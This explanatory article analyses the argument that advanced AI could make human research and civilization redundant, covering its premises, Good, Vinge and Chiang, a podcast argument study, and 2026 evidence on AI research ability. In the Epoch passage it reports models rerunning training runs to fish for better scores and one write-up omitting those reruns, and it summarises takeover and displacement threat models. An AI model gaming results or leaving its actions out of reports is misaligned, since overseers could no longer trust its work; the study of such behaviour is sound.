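# Could Advanced AI Make Human Research and Civilization Redundant? The Argument and Its Premises

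## What does the argument claim, and what are its premises?

Some scientists, philosophers and writers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to become so much better than people at research that human scientists will have nothing useful to add. Some of them expect human civilization to become redundant too, because once machines make the discoveries and do the work, people will lose their place in the societies they built, or at least their say in how those societies are run. Others expect people to stay in charge of research and institutions however good the machines become.

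The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the claim about science briefly in a *Nature* article by the science writer David Adam. He sees a good likelihood that superintelligent AI will do all scientific research by 2050. "Some humans might do science as a hobby", he said, but without contributing anything useful. The article appeared on 30 December 2025, according to Hayadan's *The journal "Nature" looks to 2050*. A blogger who reprinted the forecast in Sandwalk's *These AI predictions are becoming ridiculous!* (2026) called it ridiculous and faulted Adam for not examining it critically. A bare forecast is hard to assess much further, but the reasons behind it can be tested one at a time.

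### Some terms

An AI **model** is a computer program whose behavior comes mostly from a very large set of numbers, its **weights**, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Developers set the weights through **training**, in which they run the program on enormous numbers of examples or practice tasks, measure the error in each output, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. Whatever the model learns in training is stored in the weights, and because they are only numbers, anyone who has them can copy them exactly onto another machine. **Compute** is the computing power needed to train and run a model. An **agent** is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a laboratory robot, and set to work on a goal over many steps.

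**Artificial general intelligence** (AGI) is AI that can do all the valuable work that people can do. **Superintelligence** is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Bostrom's (1997) definition of superintelligence includes "scientific creativity", along with general wisdom and social skills. Anyone who accepts that superintelligence in this sense is coming has therefore accepted most of the case that AI could make human research redundant, which leaves the question of whether it is coming.

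### The argument in steps

The argument below is a reconstruction from several authors, none of whom makes the whole argument in this form. Some of them would reject steps that others insist on. Two of the sources are the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Richard Sutton. The memory premise draws on Hinton's comparison of digital and biological minds, and the inevitability premise draws on four steps that Sutton has set out.

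1. **Capability premise.** AI will do every research task better or more cheaply than any human.
2. **Memory premise.** AI keeps and shares what it learns in ways that human brains cannot.
3. **Lifespan premise.** Human researchers spend much of a short life learning and then die, while AI has no such limit.
4. **Substitution premise.** No task will remain that research needs and only people can do.
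5. **Inevitability premise.** No person, company or government can or will prevent this outcome.
6. **Research conclusion.** Therefore research will stop needing human researchers. (From 1, 4 and 5. Premises 2 and 3 support 1.)
7. **Extension premise.** If research and production do not need people, people will lose control of civilization or their place in it.
8. **Civilization conclusion.** Therefore people will lose control of civilization or their place in it. (From 5, 6 and 7, plus a step about production that the list leaves out.)

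The memory and lifespan premises are not strictly necessary. They explain why AI should pull ahead of people and stay ahead, but the conclusion about research would still follow if AI outdid people for another reason, such as speed. They are also not sufficient, because a library stores more than any scientist can remember and lasts longer than any scientist lives, but does no research.

The capability and substitution premises look like the same claim, and if "every research task" means literally every one, the substitution premise very nearly follows. The reason to keep them apart is that some tasks may call for a person because of the kind of task they are, however easy or hard they may be. A drug trial needs human bodies. A law can require a named person to answer for an experiment. Somebody has to decide which questions deserve the money. AI could improve at everything else without touching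 any of these. (A trial volunteer is not a researcher, though, so that example keeps people in research without keeping scientists in work.)

The argument is also missing a step, because the extension premise begins "if research *and production* do not need people", but the research conclusion covers only research. Someone could accept that machines will do all the physics without accepting that they will do all the farming and nursing. The argument could naturally fill this gap by adding that AI able to do all research could also do the research that automates everything else. The British statistician I. J. Good had this idea early. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he expected the main machines to design cheap robots so efficient that they would cause unemployment. This step is plausible, but it is a further claim about robots, costs and demand, and it could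 be false even if the research conclusion is true.

The inevitability premise changes both conclusions from "could" to "will". A reader who rejects it can still accept every other step and treat the argument as a warning.

### Three senses of "redundant"

Suppose a woman founded an engineering firm and has since retired. The firm designs bridges just as well without her, so she is redundant in the sense of **not needed for the output**. She is not necessarily redundant in the sense of **not valued**, because her old colleagues may be fond of her and her family's love never depended on her work. Nor is she necessarily **without authority**, because she may still own the firm, and then she can dismiss the director or sell the business. A founder can also be needed but lack authority, as when a board forces her out even though the firm badly needs her designs.

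The research conclusion is only about output. Bostrom's hobbyists are redundant in that sense, but his forecast leaves open whether anyone values them and who decides what the machines investigate. The civilization conclusion is about authority, and also about value if "place" means standing in the eyes of others. The argument gets from the first conclusion to the second only through the extension premise. The founder keeps control of the firm through property law, which works because other people staff the courts and obey them. The analogy cannot show whether anything comparable would protect humanity as a whole when machines might be doing the work of the courts as well.

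Human scientists might also lose control of research while they still have plenty to contribute. Researchers quoted in King's College London's *AI could soon run science itself, researchers suggest* describe systems that propose hypotheses, design experiments, analyse the results and start again without a break. They suggest that scientists may no longer be in control once AI runs this whole cycle.

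### Where the argument comes from

The core of the argument comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design an even better one. Human intelligence would fall far behind in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". Good concluded that such a machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", as long as it was docile enough to explain how people could control it.

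If the proviso holds, people are redundant for the output but keep their authority, like the founder who still owns the firm. Good did not assume it would hold. He raised the possibility "that the human race will become redundant" without specifying in what sense, but he contrasted it with the chance of the race "surviving indefinitely", which suggests he meant something worse than people no longer needing to work. He still wanted the machine built, and his paper opens with the assertion that human survival depends on building one early.

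Most of the other premises already appear in some form in Good's work. In his 1962 essay, he expected an explosive development of science in which "human scientists might have to take a back seat". He also offered a memory premise, that machines could link up closely enough to act as one, while human committees have to rely on speech. His 1965 paper contains an early form of a lifespan premise, that a person cannot learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime. Good added that a machine could already store that many without much difficulty, but that machines lacked the human facility in recall. Even recall would not be enough, he thought, because the greatest mental achievements "depend on more than memory". So although Good was the first to compare human and machine memory in this way, he did not think the comparison established the capability premise.

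An editor of the volume in which the 1962 essay appeared also disputed the substitution premise, in a note added to the end of the essay. The editor argued that human scientists might keep an advantage in some very hard fields because they can draw clues from experiences that do not translate into machine language. The editor's example was psychical research, which has since lost credibility, but the objection does not depend on that example.

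The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge added more pessimistic premises. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) objected that the machine Good described would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also stated the inevitability premise, that if superhuman intelligence can happen, it will, even if governments are in deadly fear of it. He reasoned that each advance in automation brings such a large competitive advantage that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. In passing, he reported an early version of the extension premise, the engineer Eric Drexler's remark about nanotechnology that governments might decide they no longer need citizens. Vinge allowed that machine intelligence might never arrive, and he thought that people have some freedom to set the initial conditions because they start the process.

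Forecasts of when greater-than-human intelligence will arrive have a poor record. In 1962, Good guessed 1978. Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and that period has not yet ended. A missed date shows that the forecaster misjudged the timing, but it is much weaker evidence that a step in the argument is wrong.

The essay *More-than-human science* describes an "automated scenario" that the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys distinguished well before the current generation of AI. In this scenario, computers would take over science completely because their capacity for reasoning, modelling and theorising would far exceed that of humans. People would no longer be needed to produce scientific results, but the scenario does not include any claim about who would govern.

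Fiction provides the clearest case of the research conclusion without the civilization conclusion. Ted Chiang's "Catching crumbs from the table" (Chiang 2000) is a one-page story in *Nature*, renamed "The Evolution of Human Science" for a 2002 collection (Black Gate, *Birthday Reviews*). Its superior minds are "metahumans", people whose parents chose a gene therapy for them as embryos. They share their findings through a direct neural link that ordinary brains cannot use. The narrator, apparently the editor of a scientific journal, reports that no one has submitted original research for 25 years. Some human scientists have left the field. The rest interpret metahuman work by deciphering translations of papers, taking devices apart to learn the physics behind them, and observing laboratories from a distance, including a giant collider under the Gobi Desert.

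Yet these humans are "in no danger of assimilation or extinction". Goods are abundant, humans and metahumans do not compete, and almost no parents choose the therapy any more, so human culture continues. The narrator also finds a use for human research, which could look for a treatment that would let ordinary people upgrade their minds gradually. Metahumans might never think to look for one because they are largely unaware of human concerns. Chiang therefore denies the extension premise and gives some reason to doubt the substitution premise.

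Chiang's story shows that human research could become redundant without civilization becoming redundant too, but not that this is likely. The story stipulates abundance and an absence of competition, which a defender of the extension premise would dispute. Its metahumans also have human parents, a tie that AI systems would lack. And the narrator, writing in a journal that has no new research to publish, has strong reason to console its readers.

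### A recent academic version

El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, come closest to making the whole argument. The two management scholars in Tunis start from Good and Bostrom. They complain, fairly, that writers use AGI, superintelligence and ultraintelligence interchangeably, and they reserve "ultraintelligence" for AI that surpasses all human intelligence and can also improve its own design. Their memory premise is that human knowledge, much of it tacit, is lost with the person who holds it, whereas AI models can immediately copy and share whatever they learn. They argue that AI's advance is inevitable, citing "Gabor's Law", the maxim that whatever is technically possible ends up happening. They also argue that competition would prevent a halt, because if one company stopped, another would continue, and if the United States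 slowed down, China would not.

Their ending is milder than most. If AI displaces humanity, they expect it to happen "through gradual obsolescence rather than direct destruction", as a more stable and less fallible form of intelligence takes over peacefully. Elsewhere in the same conclusion, however, they describe extinction as a side effect of machines pursuing goals that have little to do with people. This is a different outcome, because people could become obsolete and still survive.

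El Louadi and Ben Romdhane are least consistent about the inevitability premise. In the body of the paper, they observe that AGI depends on politics as well as engineering, cite regulation and calls for a moratorium, and deny that the evidence establishes an inevitable trajectory. Yet in the conclusion they list "cognitive inevitability" among their findings, then ask whether limiting technological progress may be necessary, which would be pointless if nobody could limit it. Gabor's Law does not support the premise, because it is only a saying and people have left many possible technologies unbuilt.

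The paper also claims that if AI reached an IQ of 1,000, which it equates with a million times human problem-solving capacity, people would account for 0.0001% of the total and become "computationally irrelevant". The division is correct, but the inputs mean very little. IQ scores rank people against other people, usually with 15 points to a standard deviation, so 1,000 would be sixty standard deviations above the average, where there is nobody to calibrate the test on. The paper gives no derivation for the factor of a million. A small share of total capacity also would not by itself make anyone redundant in any of the three senses, just as the founder is not redundant merely because she does none of her firm's drawing work.

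The pair concede that the intelligence explosion is a theoretical idea without empirical confirmation. They reply that the lack of confirmation does not show that it won't happen. This is true, but it gives no reason to expect an intelligence explosion, since the same is true of many things that never happen.

### How common the argument is, and what people dispute in it

Most of these sources give one person's view, but *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) maps how guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, whose interviews often last two or three hours, reason about AI risk. It covers nearly all of episodes 1 to 493, from April 2018 to March 2026.

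Language models summarized what each guest said about AI's risks and effects. Two models then independently identified each conclusion in the summary and the premises that supported it, and a third compared the two versions and produced a final one. The models labelled every premise as one of five types: a definition, a present or past fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, or a value judgment. They also added premises that a speaker needed but had not stated. This produced 1,943 conclusions, about three quarters of which rested on at least one unstated premise.

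Of these conclusions, 209 concerned existential risk, the risk that AI ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The models classed 106 as pessimistic, 87 as optimistic and 16 as neutral. Koçak and colleagues grouped the arguments by causal mechanism, and one group closely matched the redundancy argument. In these arguments, AI first reaches or exceeds human ability across broad domains. People then no longer contribute anything unique and necessary, and become a "biological bottleneck". AI systems replicate and operate on their own, or count as the next stage of development. Finally, AI takes over the dominant role and leaves people marginal or obsolete. This reasoning appeared 7 times, from 6 speakers, so it was a recurring minority view among these pessimists. The most common pessimistic mechanism, in which a superintelligence with the wrong goals eliminates or displaces humanity,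 appeared 14 times, from 12 speakers.

Guests rarely worried about the research conclusion on its own, and those who talked about AI doing science mostly looked forward to it. The models classified only 13 conclusions under scientific discovery and medicine, and 11 of those were optimistic.

Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic with pessimistic arguments about existential risk and identified where each pair disagreed. They separated root disagreements from those that would disappear once a root was resolved. Claims about causes made up 40.1% of the roots but 28.6% of the premises in the arguments, and forecasts made up 25.7% of the roots but 10.7% of the premises. Factual claims made up only 19.0% of the roots, compared with 38.6% of the premises, and value judgments were also under-represented among the roots. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the risks are manageable, and Roman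 Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control is impossible, both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI's abilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

If that pattern holds for the redundancy argument, evidence can help in assessing it, because its premises are mainly forecasts and claims about causes. But values may matter more here than the averages suggest. Four speakers gave as a reason for optimism that machines could carry Earth's life and legacy into space even if biological humans died out. These speakers expect an outcome very similar to the one the pessimists expect, but they welcome it.

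The study's speakers are guests whom one podcaster chose to invite, so its numbers, including the count of seven, are not reliable evidence about experts in general, let alone the public. Language models extracted the chains, and two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 without reservation. But the students checked the chains against model-written summaries, not the interviews, so they could not have caught errors in the summaries. The totals also depend on the software version. From the same thirty summaries, the November 2025 version extracted 109 chains and the June 2026 version extracted 200, so the count of seven could easily have been 4 or 12.

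## How much research can AI already do without people?

By the end of 2026, AI had a substantial research record against which to test the capability premise, that AI will outdo people at every research task. AI had helped settle a mathematical question that people had failed to answer for more than 160 years. It had also written research papers that experts rejected without hesitation. The amount people contributed and the quality of the checking vary greatly between these cases.

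### Mathematics and computer science

Throughout the summer of 2026, AI models offered proofs of decades-old conjectures almost every week, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026). In July, Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, Howlett (2026) reports in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*. The conjecture says that if a map built from polynomials has the same nonzero Jacobian determinant everywhere, then another polynomial map reverses it. The determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near a point. Claude's disproof was a counterexample short enough to fit in a tweet. Anyone can check a counterexample of this kind by working out the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place.

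On September 8, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. The proof shows that when a smooth external force acts on the fluid, some smooth starting flows develop a singularity, where the solution breaks down, within a finite time. The case without a force is still open. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) that the proof is 166 pages long and took at least about $15 million of compute. He thought that probably no human had yet read and understood it. An OpenAI model verified the answer in **Lean**, a language for writing proofs in which a computer checks every step.

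How much humans contributed to this result is disputed. All sides agree that it builds on an approach that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa pioneered in recent years. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, also played a part, but Buckmaster's account of that part differs substantially from OpenAI's. According to Aaronson, OpenAI joined the effort with vastly greater resources after hearing of progress on the problem. The case therefore shows that AI can develop a promising human approach into an extremely difficult proof, but it is unknown whether AI would have found the approach on its own.

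On November 20, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take someone about twelve years to read full time at five seconds a line. Lean checks the steps, so a person only has to confirm that the final theorem states Riemann's conjecture correctly. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

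People did a different job in October's main result in theoretical computer science, where they simplified and strengthened a proof that an internal Anthropic model had produced. The two specialists, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, could hardly have done this without understanding the proof. It concerns two problems. The 3SUM problem asks whether a list of *n* numbers contains three that add up to zero. The standard method takes about *n*² steps, and many computer scientists assumed that no method could lower the exponent 2. They made a similar assumption about the exponent 3 for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026) disproves both assumptions by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. The practical gain is tiny. For a billion numbers, the new 3SUM exponent saves less than 2% of the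 steps, even ignoring overheads. The result matters because researchers had used the two assumptions to argue that many other problems have no fast solution.

By mid-September, Aaronson no longer expected that anyone would ever again need him to prove a theorem. "Human mathematicians are forevermore dethroned as the main theorem-proving entities on planet earth", he wrote, in a line that Quanta Magazine quotes. This has held up well as a claim about proving theorems, and the later Riemann proof supports it. But mathematicians also decide which problems are worth working on and which approaches look promising, and people did at least some of that work on both Navier–Stokes and Riemann. Cost also matters, because the premise includes the words "better or more cheaply". OpenAI spent at least fifteen times the value of the prize. Very few theorems would justify spending that much, though the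 cost of the first solution to a famous problem is a poor guide to what such work will cost later.

### How long a task can AI complete?

Famous problems are too few and too varied to give a rate of progress. The evaluation nonprofit METR has tried to provide one with a measure called the **time horizon**. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software. It then runs a model on the same tasks and estimates how the model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a 27-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. The time horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself takes, and a 50% success rate would be too low for a human employee.

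In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about one hour. They found that horizons double about every 3.6 months, and that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization.

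The trend is more certain than the individual numbers. When Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours early in 2026, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long they would take people instead of measuring it. In January, Cotra had forecast that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, but by March thought this was much too low. November's 27 hours is close to the January forecast, but METR had changed the tasks by then, so the comparison is only approximate.

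An outside reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), reached a similar conclusion. It allowed for errors in the human times, such as those from ignoring people who tried a task and failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less stable. One plausible systematic error would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time.

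METR's November update also included tasks that require judgment, and the models did much worse on them. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review. METR's staff design evaluations themselves, so they know what a useful one looks like, though they may also have high standards.

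### Inside the AI companies

AI research matters especially to the redundancy argument because Good's intelligence explosion depends on machines that improve machines. It is also the field companies have the most reason to automate, and they have begun to publish figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

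In November, a second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated how often agents finished research assignments without human intervention. EconoTimes gives the main figures in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For assignments that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For those of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate varied even more by kind of work. Agents needed no intervention 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when they wrote the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise may not reflect ability alone.

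These rates seem at odds with METR's results. A model with a time horizon of 27 hours should be able to complete most three-hour tasks, but OpenAI's agents needed help with more than half of them. The most likely explanation is that METR's tasks come with full instructions and a way to score the answer, while real assignments depend on a large body of existing code and on things that colleagues know but never wrote down. Researchers may also step in when an agent would eventually have succeeded without help. OpenAI's figures are better evidence than the time horizon of how much research AI does *without people*, although OpenAI has an interest in the answer.

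According to The Decoder's summary, Anthropic said in June that Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, and that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. That figure counts all decisions equally, even though some matter more than others. A laboratory might make a hundred choices about what to run next and one about whether to abandon the project, and the person who makes that last choice still matters.

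The nearest thing to an outside audit is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its central estimate, as Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from growing, though economic models of research differ on this point. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimated doubling also describes a company full of researchers who use AI, and it is equally consistent with people having become unimportant there and with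 their work having become twice as valuable.

### Can AI carry out a whole research project?

Until recently, the main evidence on complete projects came from peer review. In 2025 a system called AI Scientist-v2 produced three papers for a workshop at an AI conference, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Another system, Zochi, produced a paper that was accepted into the main proceedings of a leading conference on language research, though people helped prepare the manuscript. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* why such successes prove little. A developer can submit many papers and mention only the ones that get in. Acceptance is also partly luck. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

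Kirgis and colleagues therefore designed a stricter test. They gave AI agents the central questions of two good papers that were not yet public, and asked each paper's authors to grade the answers as if they were reviewing for a top conference. The agents could not have seen the findings, and the graders had spent months on the same questions. One question concerned the personas that language models take on and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is getting data unlike what it started with. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, further credit for experiments and full access to the web.

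The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the results. People fixed a bug in the agents' software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. The agents did better than experts had predicted. Nine of the 11 collaborators who gave a prediction in advance had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors.

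The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' first ideas were sensible and close to the authors' own, but the agents dropped the ambitious ones after weak tests on small or made-up datasets. The agent with the persona question planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. One of the authors, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget left. The agents could also send drafts to AI reviewers. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the authors later made. The agents needed to start again, but instead they added caveats and narrowed their claims.

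Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and different software, nearly every failure recurred. Both papers also failed clearly, since they ran over the page limit, which alone would have disqualified them.

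*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a narrower test, in which the research group Epoch AI checked whether AI could match a single recent invention, a training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the paper that introduced this method and had no internet access. Epoch AI gave each model 3,000 hours on graphics processors, the chips that run AI experiments, and instructions to devise a new method that would beat a strong existing one.

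Neither model came close to matching the human method's gain. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of it, but Sol's method made training much slower, and the figure falls to 15% when running times are equal. Even that gain seems to have come from techniques Sol had copied. Fable scored 2% in Owen's (2026) longer report under the same title, which is effectively no improvement. Both models then repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better result. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), and Sol's write-up omitted its own reruns. Anyone using these models for research would have had to check every claim they made, which removes part of the benefit.

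Kirgis and colleagues found the opposite. Their agents dropped attractive claims when the data contradicted them, and showed no sign of hiding or misrepresenting experiments. One possible reason is that Epoch's models were trying to beat a set score and could inflate their results to do so, while the other agents had to satisfy reviewers.

Newer models also took Owen and Bye's test. The training data for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 probably included the human paper, so the test no longer measured whether they could invent anything. Astra scored highest, with a method derived from a partial reconstruction of the human one. Fable 5.1 tried to reconstruct the method but gave up after discouraging experiments. No model matched the original result, even in a separate trial in which Fable 5 had the paper's text. Having the right idea was not enough, which qualifies the good news about engineering,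 because an agent can keep hundreds of experiments running and still fail to get a delicate method to work.

One reason to discount both tests a little is that they compare AI with human projects that succeeded, and neither measured how often people fail. Most researchers who used 3,000 processor-hours to look for a new training method would also find nothing worth publishing. The comparison is a fair test of the capability premise, which says that AI will outdo *any* human, but it understates how well AI compares with an ordinary researcher in an ordinary week.

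Epoch also tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) concluded in *The Epoch Brief* that AI could "not yet" take over. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the marking scheme (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). An Epoch researcher had earlier tried to automate his own job, and AI failed every task. The new score is a great improvement if the tasks are at all comparable, but someone still has to find what is missing from the models' work.

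### Ideas, execution and judgment

AI researchers had largely anticipated this pattern. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, most from leading companies and universities. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming, then works more independently and finally makes discoveries. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder to automate. They tended to say that AI lacked creativity or "research taste".

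Two of them argued that AI can produce any number of ideas, and that the hard part is telling the good ones from the bad. One doctoral student pointed out that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are enormously valuable, that experts with decades of experience struggle to recognize the few, and that models tend to learn what is typical. The later experiments fit this explanation better than the one about creativity. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested started with hypotheses much like the experts' own, then misjudged which to keep and when the evidence was good enough. Even the AI reviewers, which spotted many of the fatal flaws, listed them with minor complaints as if they all mattered equally. Still, the collaborators on that study disagree about whether to call the failures a lack of creativity or of judgment, and the two are hard to separate.

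The interviews are better evidence of how researchers think than of how many hold each view, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people, did not choose them at random, and had one person sort the answers into themes. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers know more about unreleased systems, but they work for firms that profit from this belief. One of them suggested watching for a 40-hour time horizon and thought reaching it might take another five doublings. By METR's November figure of up to 27 hours, most of those doublings have happened in little more than a year.

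*Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (Zhang, 2026) divides social science work between people and AI slightly differently. Zhang built a set of 26 AI skills that covers a study from first idea to journal submission. He argues that every stage includes some tasks that follow explicit rules, which AI does well, and others that depend on unwritten knowledge of the field, which it does poorly. He concludes that people should keep the second kind of task at every stage, rather than a whole stage such as theory or interpretation. He did not test this framework, but it describes the rejected papers rather well, since the same agent could typeset a paper perfectly and fail to identify which finding belonged at the front.

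### Why success is uneven

AI's research successes are mostly in areas where a machine can check whether an answer is right. This is partly because of **reinforcement learning**, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The checker must be fast, cheap to run and hard to exploit. Lean is such a checker for mathematics, and automated tests do a similar job for software. Nothing comparable exists for choosing a research direction, where it may take years to judge whether the choice was good and experts may still disagree. A checker also helps after training, because a model can make thousands of failed attempts at a proof and use up only compute, as long as something reliably picks out the one that works.

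Epoch AI found the same division when it looked for a recent acceleration in AI progress. Progress had sped up on three measures, which mostly covered programming and mathematics. A fourth measure showed no clear change, possibly because companies had not aimed their reinforcement learning at that kind of task. However, Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for comparison on that measure.

Laboratory science falls somewhere in between, because experiments can check an answer but do so slowly. Work by Boiko and colleagues, cited by Zhang, showed that AI agents could already plan and run chemistry experiments in robotic laboratories in 2023, so the lack of hands is not an absolute barrier. The delay is harder to remove. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues noted that showing a new drug is effective can take months or years of laboratory work, and expected AI's milestones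 in biology and chemistry to come later for that reason. A model that learns from thousands of attempts an hour in mathematics might get only a few hundred a year from a slow experiment.

The capability premise is false today, because it says "every research task" and AI still does some tasks badly. It is much more plausible as a forecast, and the division between checkable and open-ended work may matter less than it seems to. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the progress at leading AI companies depends on open-ended research rather than steady improvement of something measurable. If most of it comes from steady, measurable improvement, AI could speed up its own development without writing a paper that NeurIPS would accept.

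The division could also disappear if an AI reviewer could reliably tell good research from bad. Developers could then use its verdicts to check models' work and train them on research itself. Kirgis and colleagues' experiments hint that this might work, because most of the AI reviewers correctly rejected the papers. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

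## Does AI remember and share knowledge better than people do?

AI is still worse than the best people at many research tasks, but the way it learns might eventually let it surpass them. One reason to expect this is the memory premise, that AI keeps and shares what it learns in ways human brains cannot. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has made the best-known case for this premise.

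### Hinton's argument

The argument grew out of an idea for saving energy. Digital computers use a lot of power to make every component behave exactly as specified, so that the same program runs identically on any of them. In a 2022 paper, Hinton considered giving up this benefit and using **analog** computers, which, like brains, compute with continuously varying quantities such as voltages. Each would learn to exploit the quirks of its own hardware. It could run on very little power, but the weights it learned would be useless in any other machine. Hinton named this **mortal computation** because "it dies with the hardware" (quoted in Kleiner, 2024, *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*). The knowledge in a digital model's weights is immortal by comparison, since anyone with a copy can load it onto new hardware.

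Hinton had always believed that making AI more like the brain would make it smarter. Then he realized that digital models have something "much better than our brains", as he says in an excerpt in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*. He set out the resulting argument in several lectures, including one at Cambridge whose abstract appears in the Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Two Paths to Intelligence* (2023). It has six steps:

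1. A brain learns by changing the connections between its own cells. No two brains have the same cells and wiring, so one person's connection strengths would be no use to anyone else.
2. When a person dies, the knowledge in those connections dies too. A younger person can acquire it only by learning to imitate what the older one says and does, which Hinton describes as "a slow and painful process".
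3. A digital model's knowledge is in its weights, which work on any suitable computer and last as long as someone keeps a copy.
4. Thousands of copies can each learn from different data and then average their weight changes, so that every copy benefits from what all of them learned.
5. Digital models can use backpropagation, a procedure that works out how much each weight contributed to an error. It scales up much better than any learning procedure yet found for analog hardware.
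6. Large-scale digital computation is therefore probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge, and may soon be much more intelligent than people.

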